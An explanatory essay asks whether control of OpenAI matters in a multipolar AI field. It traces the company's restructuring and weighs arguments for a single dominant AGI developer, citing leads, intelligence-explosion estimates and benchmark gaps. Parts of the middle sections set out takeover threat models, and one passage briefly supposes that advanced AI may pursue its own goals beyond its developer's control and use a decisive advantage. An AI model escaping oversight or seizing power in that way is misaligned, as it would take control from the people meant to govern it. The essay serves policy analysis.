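# Does it matter who controls an AI company that does not reach AGI first?

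## The dispute, the company at its centre and the terms needed

In May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told employees in a letter that the company's limit on investors' profits "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people are paid to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published the letter in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), a plan to reorganise the company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity because its founders feared what would follow if a profit-seeking company built AGI first. The profit limit was a safeguard that grew out of that fear, and Altman was now citing the number of rivals as a reason to drop it.

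His sentence relates to a wider disagreement. Some people hold that the governance of an AI company (who appoints its directors, whom those directors must serve, who receives the profits) matters only if that company is first to AGI, because the first developer would gain lasting dominance. Others hold that control of a leading firm matters even when several firms have similar technology. OpenAI is the natural test case because it has, at different times, structured itself for a future with one dominant developer and for a future with several comparable ones.

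### The fear behind OpenAI's founding

In 2015 DeepMind, a Google subsidiary, was the leading AI company and the only major one openly trying to build AGI. On 25 May Altman wrote in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with startup-like pay for the researchers and a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. Not for Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, economists, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, included the email in its evidence to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states.

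In the email, Altman worried about who would reach AGI first, and he proposed getting there before Google with an organisation that had no shareholders. In the 2025 letter, he recalled that people around OpenAI in those days pictured AGI as an oracle that could tell scientists and presidents what to do, controlled by a few trusted people who could "handle it".

By 2019 the research needed far more computing power than donations could buy. OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any returns beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to lower the multiple in later rounds. Few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would matter mainly if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders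 of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and its contract with Microsoft, a key investor, gave Microsoft no right to it.

Altman explained the reasoning to the journalist Connie Loizos. If OpenAI succeeded, he said, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In physics, a light cone is everything a signal sent from here and now could ever reach. The coalition's caption dates the remark to 2020, but the recording it appears to cite is from May 2019, two months after the cap was announced.

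The founders also feared dangers that could come from companies other than the winner. In its Charter, a statement of operating principles, OpenAI worried that AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first. The 2019 announcement also listed dangers such as machines pursuing badly specified goals and malicious people subverting AI systems already in use. Those dangers can come from any capable developer, whether or not it reaches AGI first.

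### What the terms mean

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two firms could cross this threshold of competence in the same month. Other definitions set the threshold elsewhere and so imply different arrival dates, so people may not even agree on which firm was first.

A *single-winner world* is a future in which the first developer of AGI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough that it could dominate all rivals, including states. In a *multipolar field*, several developers have comparable AI and none can dominate the rest. Reaching AGI first does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. A firm might reach AGI eight months before anyone else, fail to turn that lead into a lasting one, and be in a multipolar field by the following year.

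*Corporate control* is the power to appoint and remove a company's directors and to decide what it builds, releases and permits. In an ordinary company, control comes with ownership, because each share carries a vote and a right to part of the profits. OpenAI has separated control from the right to profits since 2019, when its investors acquired a right to profits up to the cap and signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

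The present arrangement separates money from control differently. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the equity when the reorganisation closed in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. Not for Private Gain's November update on the deal adds that only the Foundation can appoint directors, though its right to remove them is not exclusive. A reform can therefore change who gets the money without changing who controls the company, or the reverse.

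The for-profit is a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Altman noted in 2025 that Anthropic and xAI, two rival developers, had chosen the same form. OpenAI stresses that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, has to advance its mission. The coalition focuses on who can enforce that obligation. It argues that only a PBC's shareholders have *standing* (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court) to challenge how directors strike the balance, and that shareholders have a strong incentive to push for profit.

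A charity's assets must instead serve its *charitable purpose*, the aim written into its founding documents, and a state attorney general can go to court if its directors depart from that purpose. OpenAI's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

### From charity to planned share listing

OpenAI has changed its structure, or tried to, several times:

- December 2015: Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It went on to raise $130.5 million in donations.
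- March 2019: OpenAI created the capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. That control met its hardest test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon took him back.
- December 2024: OpenAI (2024) made the case for a new structure in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. A PBC would run and control the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education, but would no longer be in charge.
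- May 2025: after talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that removed the nonprofit's control. It kept the conversion to a PBC and the replacement of capped profits with ordinary stock.
- October 2025: Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the reorganisation was complete, on terms that the attorneys general had helped to shape. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.
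- June 2026: OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026).

The premise had begun to change before Altman's letter. In the December 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". Fortune (2024) suggested that this wording allowed for further changes of structure. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would let the PBC become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024).

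When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would lift the cap on returns, The Information observed that this reopened the possibility of going public, which its private investors generally wanted. OpenAI has since delayed the planned listing. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, expects the company to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). According to the latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both figures are lower than in September because investors showed less interest than OpenAI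 had expected.

### Two claims that people run together

The claim that only the winner's governance matters is about companies. If Google reached AGI in 2029 and dominated everyone from then on, OpenAI's board would have nothing left to decide, whatever its rules. The work that lawyers and officials put into those rules in 2025 would have achieved nothing.

A separate claim is that the questions of who commands the system and who gets the wealth arise only if one firm wins. On this view, when several firms sell similar AI, none has enough power or earns enough for the answers to matter much outside the firms themselves.

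Either claim could be true without the other. Even if the big questions arise only in a single-winner world, the board of a losing firm could still matter there. For instance, it could choose whether to chase the front-runner, and so push it to rush, or to stop and help, as OpenAI's Charter promises. And even if power and wealth remain serious questions among several rivals, the companies' boards might not matter, because governments and markets might settle those questions regardless of what any board did.

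The two claims also have to be tested against different evidence. One clear case of a firm that did not win, but whose board changed the outcome, would count heavily against the claim about companies. The claim about questions depends on how much a firm's leaders can do with advanced AI, and how much money can accumulate, if no firm beats all the others.

Nobody knows the winner in advance, which further limits the claim about companies. Even someone convinced that only the winner's board will have mattered has reason to care today about every firm with a fair chance of winning. If OpenAI had a one in four chance, good governance there would be worth a quarter of what it would be worth at the certain winner, which is still a great deal in a single-winner world. The claim justifies ignoring a company only if that company has no real chance of winning, or if there will be no winner.

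Altman's sentence commits him to neither claim. He applied it to the profit cap, which concerns wealth, and in the same letter he promised that the nonprofit would stay in control. In September 2026, when OpenAI had strong rivals, he defended its unusual structure. Ma reported him saying that OpenAI had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time" and that the present moment was "kind of why", because the company had to be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". So he seems to think the single-winner premise is out of date where money is concerned, but he doesn't seem to think the case for nonprofit control depended on it.

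### The two sides

Those who think governance matters only for the winner argue that if one developer could dominate the world, everyone would have a stake in who sat on its board, and a nonprofit parent or a cap on profits would be a sensible precaution. If no developer can, customers can leave, competitors can catch up and governments remain stronger than any laboratory. An AI company is then a large business, and ordinary business law is suitable for it. Even then, special structures have disadvantages. OpenAI argued in a court filing that its structure made it harder to attract investment and skilled staff, because every significant competitor could offer conventional equity. In his letter, Altman also says he now expects AGI to be a tool in everyone's hands and trusts that people will do far more good than harm with it.

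Those on the other side answer that a firm can do great harm or hold great power without dominating the world. A leading developer can release an unsafe system, press its rivals to cut corners or put its AI at the service of its own executives, and its directors are among the few people who could stop it. Two of their arguments do not depend on a race. One is that a company should keep its commitments to public authorities, and the other is that charitable assets must go on serving their purpose. Not for Private Gain, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, pointed out that winning was never OpenAI's purpose. Brockman said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", and under the Charter OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to build AGI well. When OpenAI revised its plan, a group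 of AI experts and legal scholars wrote to the attorneys general again. According to Lawfare, they warned that key decision-makers would no longer have a "primary fiduciary duty" to the charitable mission, meaning a legal obligation to put it first. The coalition thought that having rivals made this duty more important, because it was the main thing that set OpenAI apart from them.

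## How being first could settle who holds power

The view that only the winner's governance matters rests on an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought one AI project could end up dictating the future if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, written for a reading group on the book, that he meant an advantage "sufficient for complete world domination". No state has that today, although several could wreck the world. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require a position that no present or future attack could overturn.

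For an AI company to gain lasting power by being first, five things have to happen in turn: it reaches AGI first, its AI speeds up its research, its lead over other firms grows, it turns that lead into economic, cyber or military superiority, and it keeps what it has gained. Some firm will be first under any given definition of AGI, so the first step is in doubt only for a particular company, whose chances depend partly on how far apart the developers are today. Most of the dispute is about the other four steps.

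### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI to build AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe a loop in which better AI amounts to a larger and faster research staff, which then builds better AI. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such a company employs now.

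Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. If *r* is above 1, the research staff grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 it slows. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

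One objection is that other bottlenecks would slow progress. Experiments use scarce computing power, and training a new model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing at will. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that a runaway loop needs no extra chips and that there are ways around slow training and costly experiments, such as improving a model that is already trained or finding ways to train with less computing power. Nobody knows how much these workarounds would help. Chan and colleagues concede that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

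The loop does not appear to sustain itself yet. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong it would have to be. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, on which Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows (about 1)
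- how much research effort one more point of capability adds (unknown)
- how strongly capability responds to better algorithms (about 6.5)

The product has to exceed 1, so each new point on the index would have to make research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5). To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point, and they think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high. They also think the return per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

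According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that AI assists research, that better AI reinforces this assistance, and that the process can sustain itself. Anthropic's figure is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two. Even a real acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term it is more likely in work with quick, checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy. A firm could therefore have a large lead in software but almost none in manufacturing.

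### What happens to a three-month lead

Suppose firm A reaches AGI three months before firm B, and the AI immediately makes A's research ten times faster. In those three months, A makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace. B, still working at the old pace, makes three months' progress and reaches AGI. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, counting from the point of AGI.

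| Months after A reaches AGI | A's position | B's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The gap in technology grows tenfold because B has not yet sped up, and it stops growing as soon as B does. B stays three months behind A throughout, reaching at month six the level A reached at month three. A therefore ends up with far more technology than B, but no more time to use it than it had at the start.

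Much then depends on whether A's research keeps accelerating. If it does, the gap in capability keeps widening even though B is always three months behind. If it slows down instead, B narrows the gap. Bostrom had the accelerating case in mind. In Grace's summary, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

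*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two rival countries. In its scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI makes research ten times faster along the way, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. A follower six months behind on the same path would be less than halfway there when the leader finished.

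But Gan's follower also learns from the leader. Gan assumes the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These assumptions imply that 81% of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because copying slows as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of what any country can do.

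The most serious objection to this link is that the leader's technology can leak. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a small example in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it showed a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Spies can take more, including the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined state. A rival that steals the finished model erases the lead if it has the skill to run and improve it.

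Supporters of the argument can reply that secrecy gets easier as AI takes over the research, since fewer people know anything worth stealing and the AI can help guard the system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may happen. Whether it does depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which nobody yet knows.

### Turning a lead into power over others

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI research could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that industry would probably expand explosively as a result. If one firm had such progress to itself, it could outgrow everyone else and might not need to attack anyone.

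Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a guest note on Grace's page. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Budgets have grown enormously since 2014, and a team with 100 times the budget would need only a hundredth of that increase. His point about selling has held up better, because an AI company that sells access to its best model makes its customers more capable, and some of them are its competitors.

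Forethought worked through the economics in more detail, starting with countries. When AI and robots can do the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a bigger economy may grow faster. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. The larger *Y*₀ is, the sooner the denominator nears zero and output shoots up, so the largest economy outgrows the rest. But the other countries can pool their output through trade, so the leader needs to start with more than half of the world economy. It also has to stop its technology from spreading. Forethought found the objection that technology would spread fairly convincing, and concluded that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

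A company would have a harder time. Forethought imagines one that has automated its research and bought up most of the world's AI chips, so it controls nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking. It still needs factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its holdings every month, which would bring them to $512 trillion. Forethought had estimated that doubling would take about one year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. In a later addition, the author called fast doubling more plausible, because the company would by then have AI well beyond the first AGI. Overall, Forethought judged the scenario "plausible" but "unlikely".

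Military superiority might require fewer factories, but it would have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), describe superintelligence as a way to fast-track all future military innovation. It might, for example, make the oceans "transparent", so that its owner could find other countries' nuclear submarines. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power requires taking away its ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Removing most of its arsenal isn't enough, because a few surviving warheads could still destroy cities.

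The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering the levels of AI capability. A power at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They also note the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which someone has to build.

Cyber operations look like the fastest route, since they need no factories. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as a place where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, but they also observe that defences in largely digital fields can move at AI speed. The outcome would depend largely on whether the victims had decent AI of their own.

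### Governments would not just watch

All this assumes that no state interferes. The first concern is the firm's own government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a host government can block a company's products, shut down work on more advanced models and, unless it binds itself not to, nationalise the company. Christiano, in a comment under Grace's notes, thought others were significantly more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

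If a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage, a foreign government has strong reason to sabotage its data centres or even bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that merely pursuing such an advantage could tempt rivals to act before it is too late.

There are replies to both points. Forethought suggests that the firm could lobby hard, fight in court and make the government too reliant on its services to move against it. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key officials. Governments might also fail to notice in time, though the vast data centres of today's leading developers make them much easier to watch than the small secret projects that worried Bostrom in 2014. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow AI down without stopping it, because algorithms and chips keep improving elsewhere. Sabotage may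 also get harder as security improves, until missiles are the only option left. The threat could then lead to nuclear war.

These replies support the idea of a single winner better than the idea that the winner would be a company. If the United States took over the leading developer in the final months, the world might still end up with one dominant power, but the company's charter and board would have little influence over how that power was used. OpenAI is therefore less likely to dominate than its technology is.

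### Keeping the position, or declining it

A lead that rivals can close in a year does not give lasting dominance. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first to build superintelligence could make its position permanent by forcing every other AI programme to stop, through threats or war. Forethought describes a less violent method, in which the leader claims the resources of the solar system before its growth reaches the limits of technology. Otherwise, followers would catch up once it reached those limits. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever took the rest would stay ahead for good.

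The plan also requires the winner to keep control of its own AI, and no company wins if that fails. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the strategy may be "fundamentally flawed" because advanced AI will probably have goals of its own. Faster research helps a company take the lead, but it also leaves less time for checks, which makes the AI harder to control.

A firm that gets to AGI first might also choose not to take power. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but instead of using them to conquer the world, it proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western countries could outvote him. People are generally wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. Bostrom thought that an AI with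 a decisive advantage would have fewer such scruples and would be more likely than a human group to use that advantage.

If this last objection is right, world domination is less likely. But whoever controlled a company capable of it would still have to decide against it, and no decision in the company's history would matter more. This is the best reason for people who hold the winner-only view to care about boards.

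### How much one firm's governance weighs

On the winner-only view, the steps combine into a simple rule:

**weight of a firm's governance = P(it is first) × P(lasting dominance, given that it is first)**

Here "dominance" means the ability to dominate, whether or not the firm uses it. Otherwise, a firm that chose restraint would count as one whose governance did not matter. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of being first and, if it is, a 30% chance of lasting dominance. The weight is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These figures are made up, but 30% is not especially pessimistic, since it is roughly the chance of completing all four later steps if each has a 75% chance. If each had a 50% chance, the 30% would fall to about 6%, and the weight to about 0.01.

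The importance of a 6% chance depends on the stakes. Suppose five firms, including OpenAI, each have a 6% chance of dominating. One of the other four then dominates in 24% of futures, and no firm does in the remaining 70%. Suppose also that OpenAI's governance matters to some degree in that 70%. The 6% still counts for more if governance matters over twelve times as much when OpenAI dominates (0.70 ÷ 0.06 is about 11.7). Altman once spoke of capturing all future value in the universe, and a factor of twelve is small on that scale.

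The same arithmetic makes the view hard to refute, which is a weakness. Every objection above lowers the probability of dominance, but an advocate can always offset that by assuming higher stakes. Even if probability times stakes is large, that doesn't show that governance is irrelevant in the 70% of futures without a winner. The claim that governance matters *only* for a winner depends on this, and no step in the argument from AGI to dominance establishes it.

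Someone who accepts that being first could settle who holds power will first want to know who would control the winning system. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, so for now the answer depends on the Foundation's board. Bostrom shows how a company can separate control from financial ownership by issuing some shares with one vote and others with a thousand. He also observes that competition reduces any one company's influence over how AGI affects the world. Anyone who wants a responsible developer to have a lot of influence therefore has a reason to prefer one leading company, or very few.

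The power to stop an AI system matters most before the system becomes dominant. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the people who control a superintelligence could ignore political checks altogether. So anyone who expects a single winner would expect a board's right to halt a project, or a regulator's right to inspect it, to become unenforceable once that project has won.

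If OpenAI won under its present structure, the Foundation would be entitled to about a quarter of the gains, not counting any shares from its warrant. That entitlement might not survive, however. In *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, which discusses an earlier version of the restructuring, Scott Alexander thought it unlikely that a company builds something godlike "yet also remains subject to the Attorney General of California". He thought the exact split between charity and investors might matter most if many companies, rather than one winner, had similar superintelligences and kept existing property rules to settle disputes between them.

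## How large the leaders' advantage is and whether it lasts

In the example of firms A and B, a three-month lead became thirty months' worth of technology once A's research ran ten times faster. The leading developers are roughly three months apart today, and the companies trying to catch up are somewhat further behind. The single-winner argument depends on whether one firm can hold such a lead until its research starts to accelerate.

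### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rates models on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48 (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*). In February Google took a four-point lead (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By the end of April OpenAI again led both rivals, by three points (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

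Anthropic took the lead on 9 June with Claude Fable 5. Its lead shrank from four points to one by mid-July, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. By then six companies, not including Google, had models that scored above 50 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). In September Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic and OpenAI as tied.

On 27 October Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, was eight points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Anthropic regained it in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points. First place changed hands at least five times in eleven months.

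Points on this index are hard to convert into time, and Artificial Analysis changes its tests so often that scores from different months are not comparable. The research group Epoch AI keeps a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data to late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the three-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic equals less than three months of progress, and it is smaller than the margins of error.

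All these scores are for models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If all three wait equally long before a release, the gaps among them stay the same. If one waits three months longer than the others, its real lead is three months larger than it looks.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

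An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so people can easily confuse how far open models trail the leaders with how far China does. If a Chinese company stopped publishing its parameters, open models would fall further behind but China would not.

Epoch AI's data show open models trailing the leading closed models by an average of four to seven months, depending on how the lag is measured. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. The average lag was four months by this test, and six if the open model has to score higher outright.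 The average gap in scores was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is about seven months.

The leaders' advantage is also hard to measure because companies release models only every few weeks or months, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading model, so its estimated lag depends on whether it is compared with the leading model that scored just above it or the one just below.

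Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have made their own comparisons by finding the older closed model that a new open one most resembles. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests hacking skills. Epoch AI has since repeated the hacking comparison with a newer model and summarises the results in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 tests, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

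| Source | Which models, and at what | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, overall | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), overall | June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
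| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, 17 tests | One snapshot | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks the makers of open models plausibly do more of this. When Artificial Analysis moved its index to mostly private tests in October, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Even that figure understated the gap, because it counted Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before the model had been published for download. Open models' lag in general ability is probably closer to eight months than to four.

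It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's overall estimate has risen slightly from its earlier average of three months, which covered 2023 to October 2025. AISI found that the lag in hacking has shrunk, having been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but its comparison leaves out the strongest closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" at hacking than the best American models.

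A small difference in scores can take many months to close. Stanford University's annual AI Index estimates the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), but every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

### How long Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of how long a lead lasts, because Anthropic thought it was too dangerous to sell openly. On 7 April 2026 the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

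In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking tests into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead. The tests mostly measured how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, though the field was already moving fast.

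It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in the first place. In May, 21 notable organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and that much extra searching would have found more flaws with an older model too. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model turned up one minor flaw and four false alarms. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model fitted the existing trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but he saw the renewed ability to build bigger models as a break from that trend.

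How soon rivals matched Anthropic's model depends on which version is compared. An early internal version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was hardly behind it. The version that Anthropic's partners received was much better. If that version was seven months ahead of trend in early April 2026, a company on trend would have reached its level in early November. A company three months ahead of trend, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5, would have reached it in early August, four months after Anthropic. These dates are projections, and given Epoch AI's wide interval, the November date could fall anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

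Later events that year are consistent with a lead of that length. In July OpenAI came within a point of Anthropic in overall ability. In October Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, around when Mythos Preview appeared or slightly before. That month its researchers also used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release. Mythos Preview had stood out in April for this same skill of turning known flaws into attacks.

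Anthropic released a modestly better model, Mythos 5, in June. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Anthropic's widely available Claude Opus 4.8. A rival that reached Anthropic's April level in August would still have been behind Anthropic.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

At the normal pace of research, a lead of four or even ten months lets a company sell a better product for a while. The lead becomes dangerous to everyone else only if AI makes the leader's research much faster, and there is conflicting evidence about that.

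In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had kept rising steadily. Gemini 4 Argon did better than the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

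Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Faster releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress. When Google followed Gemini 4 Carbon with Gemini 4 Neon in November, Artificial Analysis found only a small gain in ability. The October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measured trends.

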